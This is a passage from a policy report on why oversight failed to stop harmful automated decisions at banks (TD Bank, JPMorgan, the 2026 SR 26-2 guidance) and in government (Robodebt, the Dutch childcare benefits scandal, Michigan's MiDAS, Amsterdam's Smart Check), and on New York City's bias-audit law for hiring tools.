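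The rules that remained were also out of date. The bank added none between 2014 and 2022 and removed at least nine. In 2017, it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and three years later it added Zelle payments to two existing rules. These applied only to customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. The bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever produce an alert. Managers nevertheless told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

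TD Bank could find such problems by examining transactions just below a rule's threshold and seeing how many were suspicious. In 2018, after another bank had got into trouble for stopping these tests, a senior manager assured TD's oversight committee that TD did a lot of this testing for every rule. TD had mostly stopped by then, and over the next five years it tested one rule out of about 40. The committee had raised the right question but received a false answer, and it could have found this out by asking for the test results.

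Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. One network deposited $122 million in cash in a single account without triggering any automated alert. A rule for large cash deposits by businesses would have produced about 161 alerts on that account, but the bank had switched the rule off in 2011, intending to adjust and restore it.

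Staff had noticed another of the networks without the software's help. After its members bought more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in one day, a branch employee asked a colleague how this could not be money laundering, and the colleague agreed that it was. Some branches filed reports, but the understaffed team that handled them told branches to stop reporting certain customers unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean the bank accepted the risk. The officer in charge received regular reports that listed companies in the network as extreme outliers. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she thought other managers were receiving them too.

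Employees had repeatedly identified the gaps and proposed new rules, so competence was not the main problem. Managers rejected or postponed the proposals, often because of a policy that budgets should not grow from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge praised their own ability to stay within budget. Internal auditors reported several faults in 2020 and found them all unresolved a year later. The boards knew of the findings and the plans to fix them, and had the authority to act, but did not make sure that managers carried out the plans.

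### What the regulators changed in 2026

In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the shorter guidance that now defines effective challenge. The law firm Orrick compared the two in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
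| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex methods only; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no underlying theory are excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Analysis of overrides | Expected | No longer discussed |
| Separate reporting lines for validators | Discussed in detail | Much less emphasis |

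The new guidance also says that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the third agency involved, says more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that regulators may still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way.

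There is a reasonable case for these changes. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that SR 11-7 had become more rigid in practice than intended, especially at small local banks. A bank with two people who understand its credit model may not want one of them to spend months documenting a spreadsheet. Under SR 26-2, banks should concentrate on models that matter, judging each by its complexity, its assumptions, how much business depends on it and what the bank uses it for. For a model that matters little, keeping a record of it and watching for changes may be enough.

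The view that good validation depends on rigour and not on organisational structure is also close to existing guidance. SR 11-7 already said that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Weiland's answer about his new reporting line is good evidence for this, because an examiner who looked only at the organisation chart would have thought that JPMorgan had fixed the problem.

But Weiland's situation also supports stronger separation. Drew had hired him, and the bank's own review found that he and others still felt accountable mainly to the unit's managers. A validator who can delay a profitable model only by persuading the people who profit from it needs some outside support. Under SR 11-7, the validator could warn that examiners would object to a weak review. That warning is less convincing now that the regulators have promised not to criticise a bank for departing from the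 guidance.

The footnote offers limited reassurance. In November 2012, the OCC concluded that JPMorgan's management of its VaR models was unsafe and unsound, a finding it could still make under SR 26-2. By then the bank had already lost $6 billion. Criticism is most useful before a loss, when a regulator can point out missing tests without having to show that the whole bank is at risk. However, the OCC had the power to make such criticism in January 2012 and did not use it, so keeping that power would not have been enough.

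The new guidance also allows more exceptions. Under SR 11-7, a bank could use a model before fully validating it, for example because it lacked data, as long as it told senior managers and added other safeguards. The Federal Reserve and its partners now give "an urgent business need" as an example of an acceptable reason. They still expect the bank to consider the model's limitations and to restrict or monitor its use. But JPMorgan's traders would have said they had an urgent need, because the old model was about to stop them from trading.

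TD Bank's fixed rules would probably fall outside the new definition of a model. The regulators also withdrew, without replacing it, a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. Banks therefore have less official advice on how to test such rules, and a lack of testing was one of TD Bank's main failures. These changes would not have saved TD Bank from prosecution, because the law on money laundering applies regardless of how the guidance defines a model.

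On balance, the regulators were right to put less weight on organisation charts, but the promise not to criticise is harder to defend. JPMorgan and TD Bank were both far above the $30 billion threshold, and neither bank's problems came from following guidance too literally.

### What this means for AI

SR 26-2 still applies to most machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control generative and agentic systems. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, which may lead to new guidance.

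For now, the systems that are hardest to validate have the least specific rules. The three parts of validation were designed for models that produce a number. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but has no such figure to check when an assistant summarises a borrower's file. A bank could also move the same decision outside the scope of SR 26-2 by replacing a conventional model with a generative one.

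British evidence suggests that firms find it easier to make someone accountable for AI than to understand it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, 75% of firms were using AI. Of those, 84% had a person accountable for their approach to it. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The firms assessed themselves, so those that reported partial understanding may simply have been more honest than those that claimed complete understanding. Where a firm only partly understands its AI, the accountable person may have plenty of authority but lack the competence to know when to use it.

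Other laws can apply to lenders whose models nobody has tested properly. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects on particular groups. One model used the average default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

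Earnest could have tested for this without knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. It could have compared approval rates and loan terms between groups, then removed the college default rate and checked how much the results changed. The settlement requires the company to set up a governance system that includes such testing. The testing is still a procedure, but it produces a result the attorney general can question.

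### Has validation stopped bad models?

It is hard to find out how often validators have rejected a bank's model or forced it to change. Banks have kept model inventories and validation reports for years but rarely publish them, and there is very little research on whether validated models make fewer or less costly mistakes. The best-documented cases are failures, because internal emails become public after a large loss or a prosecution, while nobody investigates a bad model that a validator stopped before launch.

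JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded the same kinds of credit derivatives as the Chief Investment Office, offers a small piece of favourable evidence. It limited the size of individual positions, which the Chief Investment Office did not, and the OCC told Senate investigators that the investment bank actively enforced its loss limits. It also took its prices from an independent service. When JPMorgan made the Chief Investment Office use the same method in May 2012, the flattering valuations stopped. These are controls on trading rather than validations of a model, and the investment bank differed in other ways. Still, the two units had the same chief executive and the same official policies, so weak oversight was not inevitable at a bank of that size.

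SR 26-2 gives researchers a chance to learn more, because banks with assets between $1 billion and $30 billion have mostly dropped out of the guidance while larger ones remain within it. Over several years, regulators could compare banks just below and just above the new $30 billion threshold on how many models they rejected or restricted, how quickly they fixed the faults that validators found, and how accurate their credit models were. The difference might be small, because even the larger banks no longer face criticism for non-compliance alone. Regulators would need to collect the pre-April 2026 figures soon, while banks still have the records and the staff who can explain them.

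## Why did existing checks fail to stop harmful automated decisions in government?

A bank that loses track of its models can lose its own money, but a government agency that wrongly takes money from people on benefits may appear to be saving money. Those people depend on outside checks such as courts, tribunals, auditors, privacy regulators and ombudsmen (who investigate complaints about public bodies). Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all had such checks but still wrongly accused or charged thousands of people. Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications and then abandoned it.

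### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software compared the earnings people had reported with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. It used arithmetic and fixed rules, not machine learning.

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the total their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each fortnight is assigned one 26th of the year's income.

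Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar. One person earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. They then lose their job and correctly receive the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. They earn $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

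| Each fortnight out of work | Using real income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of $5,850 for someone who owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the government often added, the bill would be $6,435, almost everything the person had received. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the calculation would have been correct. But employers often gave the whole tax year as the period of employment, and exact dates would not help a casual worker whose hours changed every week.

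### The staff who used to check

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, established how the scheme came about. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to decide which files its staff should review, about 20,000 a year. An officer would look through the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details of each payment.

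Robodebt was meant to process about 867,000 discrepancies from three tax years, mostly without staff. People now had to disprove an alleged debt themselves, with evidence up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

The department had good evidence that averaging would go wrong. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have prompted a proper evaluation. Trials in 2015 then showed that only about 40% of people made contact after getting a letter, so the department would use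 averaging by default in most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### The advice that disappeared

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the law would need to change. Within weeks, its proposal to Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It also claimed that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income and would need no new law. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package meant to save $1.7 billion over five years.

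Changing the law would have meant asking Parliament to reduce people's past entitlements, which Holmes thought would certainly have met opposition. By dropping averaging from the proposal, officials also avoided parliamentary scrutiny.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services while the departments prepared the proposal, and that another had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including the head of Human Services and the minister who had approved the scheme's development. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

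### Four checks that did not hinder it

Holmes named four institutions that failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance", and deception only partly explains their failure. They were the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Office of Legal Services Coordination and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

The tribunal could identify the problem without secret documents. From 2016, its members repeatedly cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, gave detailed reasons why relying on averaging alone was unlawful. Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and an appeal would have made the issue public, as The Canberra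 Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The department did not appeal. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister later cited the Royal Commission's count of 424 relevant tribunal cases.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her point about workload is fair, but her own staff had included the ruling in a summary of cases about the scheme.

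The Ombudsman could demand documents and publish findings, but could not stop the scheme. When his office began investigating in January 2017, Social Services obtained new internal advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", and at first withheld the 2014 advice, in which lawyers had raised concerns. It handed over the 2014 advice when the investigators pressed for it, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet those concerns.

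The Ombudsman's office therefore had both pieces of advice, which plainly conflicted, before it published its report in April 2017, but it did not obtain its own legal advice. Human Services staff contributed heavily to the report, which criticised the scheme's technical problems but did not address whether averaging was lawful. This weak investigation was probably worse than none, because ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy".

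The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees legal work across the government, relied on departments to report their own significant legal issues. In 2017, Human Services' chief counsel told the office that Robodebt raised no such issue. The information commissioner was responsible for protecting personal data, not for checking debts. But even the agreed protocol for sharing tax records did not accurately describe how Human Services used them, according to Public Accountant's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

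Two other warnings never became official. The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report in 2017 when the head of Human Services decided not to have it delivered. In August 2018, a private law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version.

Court cases ended the scheme. When Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who agreed in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and settled a second case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect. This was more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.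 The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

The tribunal had understood the problem in 2016. The court's advantage was that it could make a public ruling, which the department could not treat as applying to only one person's case.

### One word in the law

Australia soon had another chance to check software against benefits law. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, unemployed people collect demerits for failures such as missing an appointment, and can eventually lose their payments. Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if they found that someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate, for example when someone had missed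 a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

Nobody changed the software when the law changed. An official still decided whether the person had an excuse and entered the answer. If the answer was no, the system cancelled the payment immediately, although the law now required an official to decide whether to cancel it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and had affected 964 people.

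The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was responsible for the new law. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the legal change. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, noticed the new wording before the bill reached Parliament. It wrote that a meeting about the change and its other questions was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

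Both agencies had quality checks, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that these could have found the error. The agencies tested whether the system followed their rules, and both believed that the rules matched the law. More of these checks would only have confirmed that the system worked as the agencies intended.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, two months after Holmes's report, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July or brief the Ombudsman's office until November. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted on the draft, because by waiting it left people on very low incomes to bear the risk that it was breaking the law.

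Parliament had also ordered the head of the department in 2022 to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. More than three years later, it had still not been issued. It was a draft when Holmes reported, and the department then held it back to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules on automation that Holmes had recommended to prevent another Robodebt.

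In fixing two other early errors in the system, the department introduced a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte concluded that it could not give any assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

Still, the agencies did better than in 2017. The department stopped the cancellations without a court order and began paying compensation. The Ombudsman, whose office had avoided the question of whether Robodebt was lawful, this time said that the government had broken the law. The department accepted all his recommendations and promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* to remove automated decisions during 2026 wherever the law requires it. Officials had apparently become quicker to stop an unlawful system once they knew about it, but no better at discovering that a system was unlawful.

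### What Dutch caseworkers were not told

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine learning model from 2013 to score applications by the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to a caseworker. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. The caseworker had to review the flagged family but received no information about why the application had scored high.

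Caseworkers could have discounted a risk score if they had known that nationality had raised it. Knowing only that the computer had rated a family as risky gave them a reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check. In 2018, many Dutch public bodies told researchers that a civil servant always reviews or investigates an algorithm's output before anyone makes a decision (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026, *Netherlands*). The tax authority could truthfully have said much the same about these families' cases.

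The model was only one cause of the harm. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a missing signature or a small unpaid fee could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Investigators suspected many families because they were targeting the families' childcare agency, not because of the model's score. A better model would have spared some people from investigation but would not have made the repayments fair.

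Several people recognised the injustice early. In March 2017, a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. In August, the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families and also called for compensation. Neither could force the authority to pay. The courts could, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule. These courts were also poorly placed to examine the model. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, people must challenge an individual decision in the administrative courts, but the use of an algorithm as such in the civil courts. Few parents could have known that the authority was using an algorithm.

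In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the government, the courts and Parliament itself, which had demanded a tough approach to benefit fraud. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority had found earlier in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, which covered anti-fraud policy more broadly, warned in 2024 that similar scandals could still happen. These findings were much stronger than the warnings of 2017, but they came after many families had lost their savings or homes.

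### Fraud without an investigator

In Michigan, many people lost benefits without any official examining their case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used programmed rules to decide unemployment benefit claims and whether claimants had committed fraud. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, alleged that the system sent people a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as proof of fraud. They also alleged that it spread earnings evenly across a three-month period, the same mistake Robodebt made, but on a smaller scale.

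The state's complete review covered more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%, as WKAR (2017) reported. The best-known figure, 93%, is too high for the system as a whole. It comes from a review of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state found that 20,965 of those it reviewed were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

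Much of the difference probably comes from staff involvement. A 2018 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that software alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that staff involvement halved the error rate. Even if it did, staff still helped to wrongly accuse nearly 10,000 people.

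The people in the full review had not appealed. An appeal could correct a false accusation only if the accused person learned of the accusation in time, understood it and knew how to respond. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state's auditor general found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. By then, the agency had said that employees would double-check the system's findings. The full review came later still, after Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had demanded one.

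These checks eventually led the state to refund $20.8 million and drop criminal charges against 186 people, but only after it had taken wages and tax refunds from people who had done nothing wrong. If staff had reviewed a random sample of a few hundred accusations in the first month, they would have found that most were false.

### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam's welfare officials knew about the childcare scandal and tried hard to avoid another. Their machine-learning model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for closer investigation. It used 15 pieces of data, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and an employee examined the applications it flagged.

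Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model for bias and tried to correct it, as critics of other systems had asked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation with other news organisations, contrasts the city with Rotterdam, which had never run code to test whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's developers found that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. They adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank.

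The city also consulted a panel of welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members objected to the whole idea because they did not want a computer to treat people who asked for help as suspects. The panel could only advise, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

For about three months in 2023, Smart Check assessed real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to MIT Technology Review, which took part in the investigation. The model also didn't reduce the number of people the city investigated, although this had been one of the main reasons for building it. The alderman responsible for welfare decided to end the project. Two council parties asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the pilot had found, and on 17 April 2024 the council agreed with the decision to stop,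 according to openresearch.amsterdam.

The live pilot was essential because earlier tests had made the model look fair. Australia's trials had also shown serious problems, but less depended on the results in Amsterdam. The city had not budgeted for large savings from Smart Check, and its caseworkers were still processing applications in the usual way, so it could stop without disrupting anything. In Australia, a Cabinet committee had approved Robodebt, and the large savings expected from it, before the trials began. After the childcare scandal, a Dutch politician may also have had more to fear from launching a biased model than from admitting that one had failed.

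Some critics thought the process had failed even though the project ended. The panel's objection was moral, and the city answered it with bias tests. If the pilot had met its targets, the city would probably have adopted Smart Check against the wishes of the people it was meant to treat fairly. Critics also asked why the city wanted to predict which applicants would make mistakes instead of finding people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. In their view, the city let the panel comment on how to build the model but not on whether to build it.

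An elected council does have to weigh the interests of taxpayers and future applicants as well as those of a panel, but the city should still have settled the panel's question first, since it needed no software to do so. Ending the project also left caseworkers making decisions on their own, and those decisions may be biased too.

### The five requirements compared

| | Robodebt | Targeted Compliance Framework | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Smart Check |
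|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials had it but hid part of it | Nobody compared the software with the new law | Caseworkers did not know the reasons for a score | Many of the accused did not understand the accusation | Bias tests and a live pilot |
| Competence | Tribunal members and some lawyers understood the problem | Policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other | An internal lawyer understood the problem | Staff played no part in most fraud findings | Technical staff could measure the bias |
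| Authority | The tribunal could cancel only individual debts | The department could pause cancellations | The lawyer and the ombudsman could only advise | Appeals corrected only individual cases | The city could stop the project |
| Time | Over two and a half years from Carney's ruling to the end | Ten months from warning to pause | Over two and a half years from the lawyer's memo to the court's change of mind | About two years before the agency promised staff checks | Stopped before full use |
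| Independence | Human Services helped to shape the Ombudsman's report | Outside lawyers found the error by chance | Parliament had demanded strictness | The state reviewed its own accusations | The alderman judged his own department's project |

The alderman who ended Amsterdam's Smart Check was also responsible for it, so oversight there was no more independent than in some of the cases where it failed. He had little to lose by judging the system honestly because the city did not yet rely on it. Once an agency relies on a system, someone outside the agency needs the power to stop it.

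In the Australian and Dutch scandals, the people who first understood the problem could only give advice or correct one case at a time. Publishing the Australian tribunal's decisions, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended, would have helped other claimants and journalists find them. A stronger remedy would let a tribunal that has cancelled several decisions for the same reason suspend the automated rule behind them until the agency changes the rule or wins an appeal. This power would sometimes delay the recovery of genuine debts. A tribunal using it in March 2017 could have stopped Robodebt six months after the full launch.

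## Do public registers, impact assessments and compulsory audits change what is deployed?

A tribunal can suspend an automated rule only after the rule has harmed people and some of them have appealed. Governments have tried three other instruments that could work sooner. A public register lists the systems an organisation uses, so that journalists, councillors and the people affected can ask about them. An impact assessment requires the organisation to consider the risks before launch, while the design is still easy to change. A compulsory audit has the system tested by someone who did not build it. Often none of these instruments includes the power to stop a system, so they depend on someone acting on what they reveal.

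New York City has the most closely studied compulsory audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. It can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

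### What the bias audit calculates

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

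American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result.

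Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers out of 200:

| | Applicants | Above the median | Ratio in the audit | Interviewed | Ratio for interviews |
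|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 18 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.11 |

The published audit would show perfect equality.

In small groups, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless figures but hides how the tool treats the smallest groups.

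Many applicants also do not state their sex or race, and the audit leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 more people applied in the first example without stating their sex, and all of them were women. The ratio for women would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the 116 audits they had collected, 83% of which lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

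The rules allow audits to use invented "test data" if there are too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports used it. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats anyone. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. An employer's published audit may therefore include little or no data on its own applicants.

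### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that a company can properly consider itself exempt if its managers play the predominant role.

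Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' role. An employer could say that a recruiter's view counts for more than the score, even if the recruiter accepts nearly every recommendation. Having such a recruiter can exempt the employer from testing the tool for bias, although experiments on reviewers give good reason to doubt that the recruiter would remove that bias.

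*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) shows how little outsiders can learn under this arrangement. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may consider itself exempt, or may have put the audit where the students could not find it, so the study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell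 graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. At $1,500 a day, a full year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

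In this first sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined more audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The difference is partly due to what was counted, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. The second finding also shows that many employers published unfavourable results.

### Two complaints in two years

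The department mostly waited for complaints before it investigated. Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and those who do know may not reach the right office. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right office. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

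The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified these companies from what they had published, so the review provides no evidence about employers that had published no audit.

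The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither. Its commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for the law and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller's test calls show why the small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying.

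The department replied that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review the audits more closely and make more use of the technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a way to look for violations that no one had reported, or to investigate fully all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, who describe the reply, work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the Comptroller's findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

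The department has since gained much of the expertise it lacked. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that there are plans to add 71 posts to the agency of about 450. In September 2026, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm.

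This makes serious enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the department's largest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about workers' pay. More staff also won't settle who is exempt unless the department has them examine how employers make decisions.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027 Connecticut will require notices but not audits, though courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. This gives employers there a reason to test their tools even if nobody asks to see the results.

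In December 2025, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. This gives employers a stronger reason to fix a tool with a low impact ratio, but also a stronger reason not to publish the ratio if they haven't fixed the tool.

### Registers with most of the systems missing

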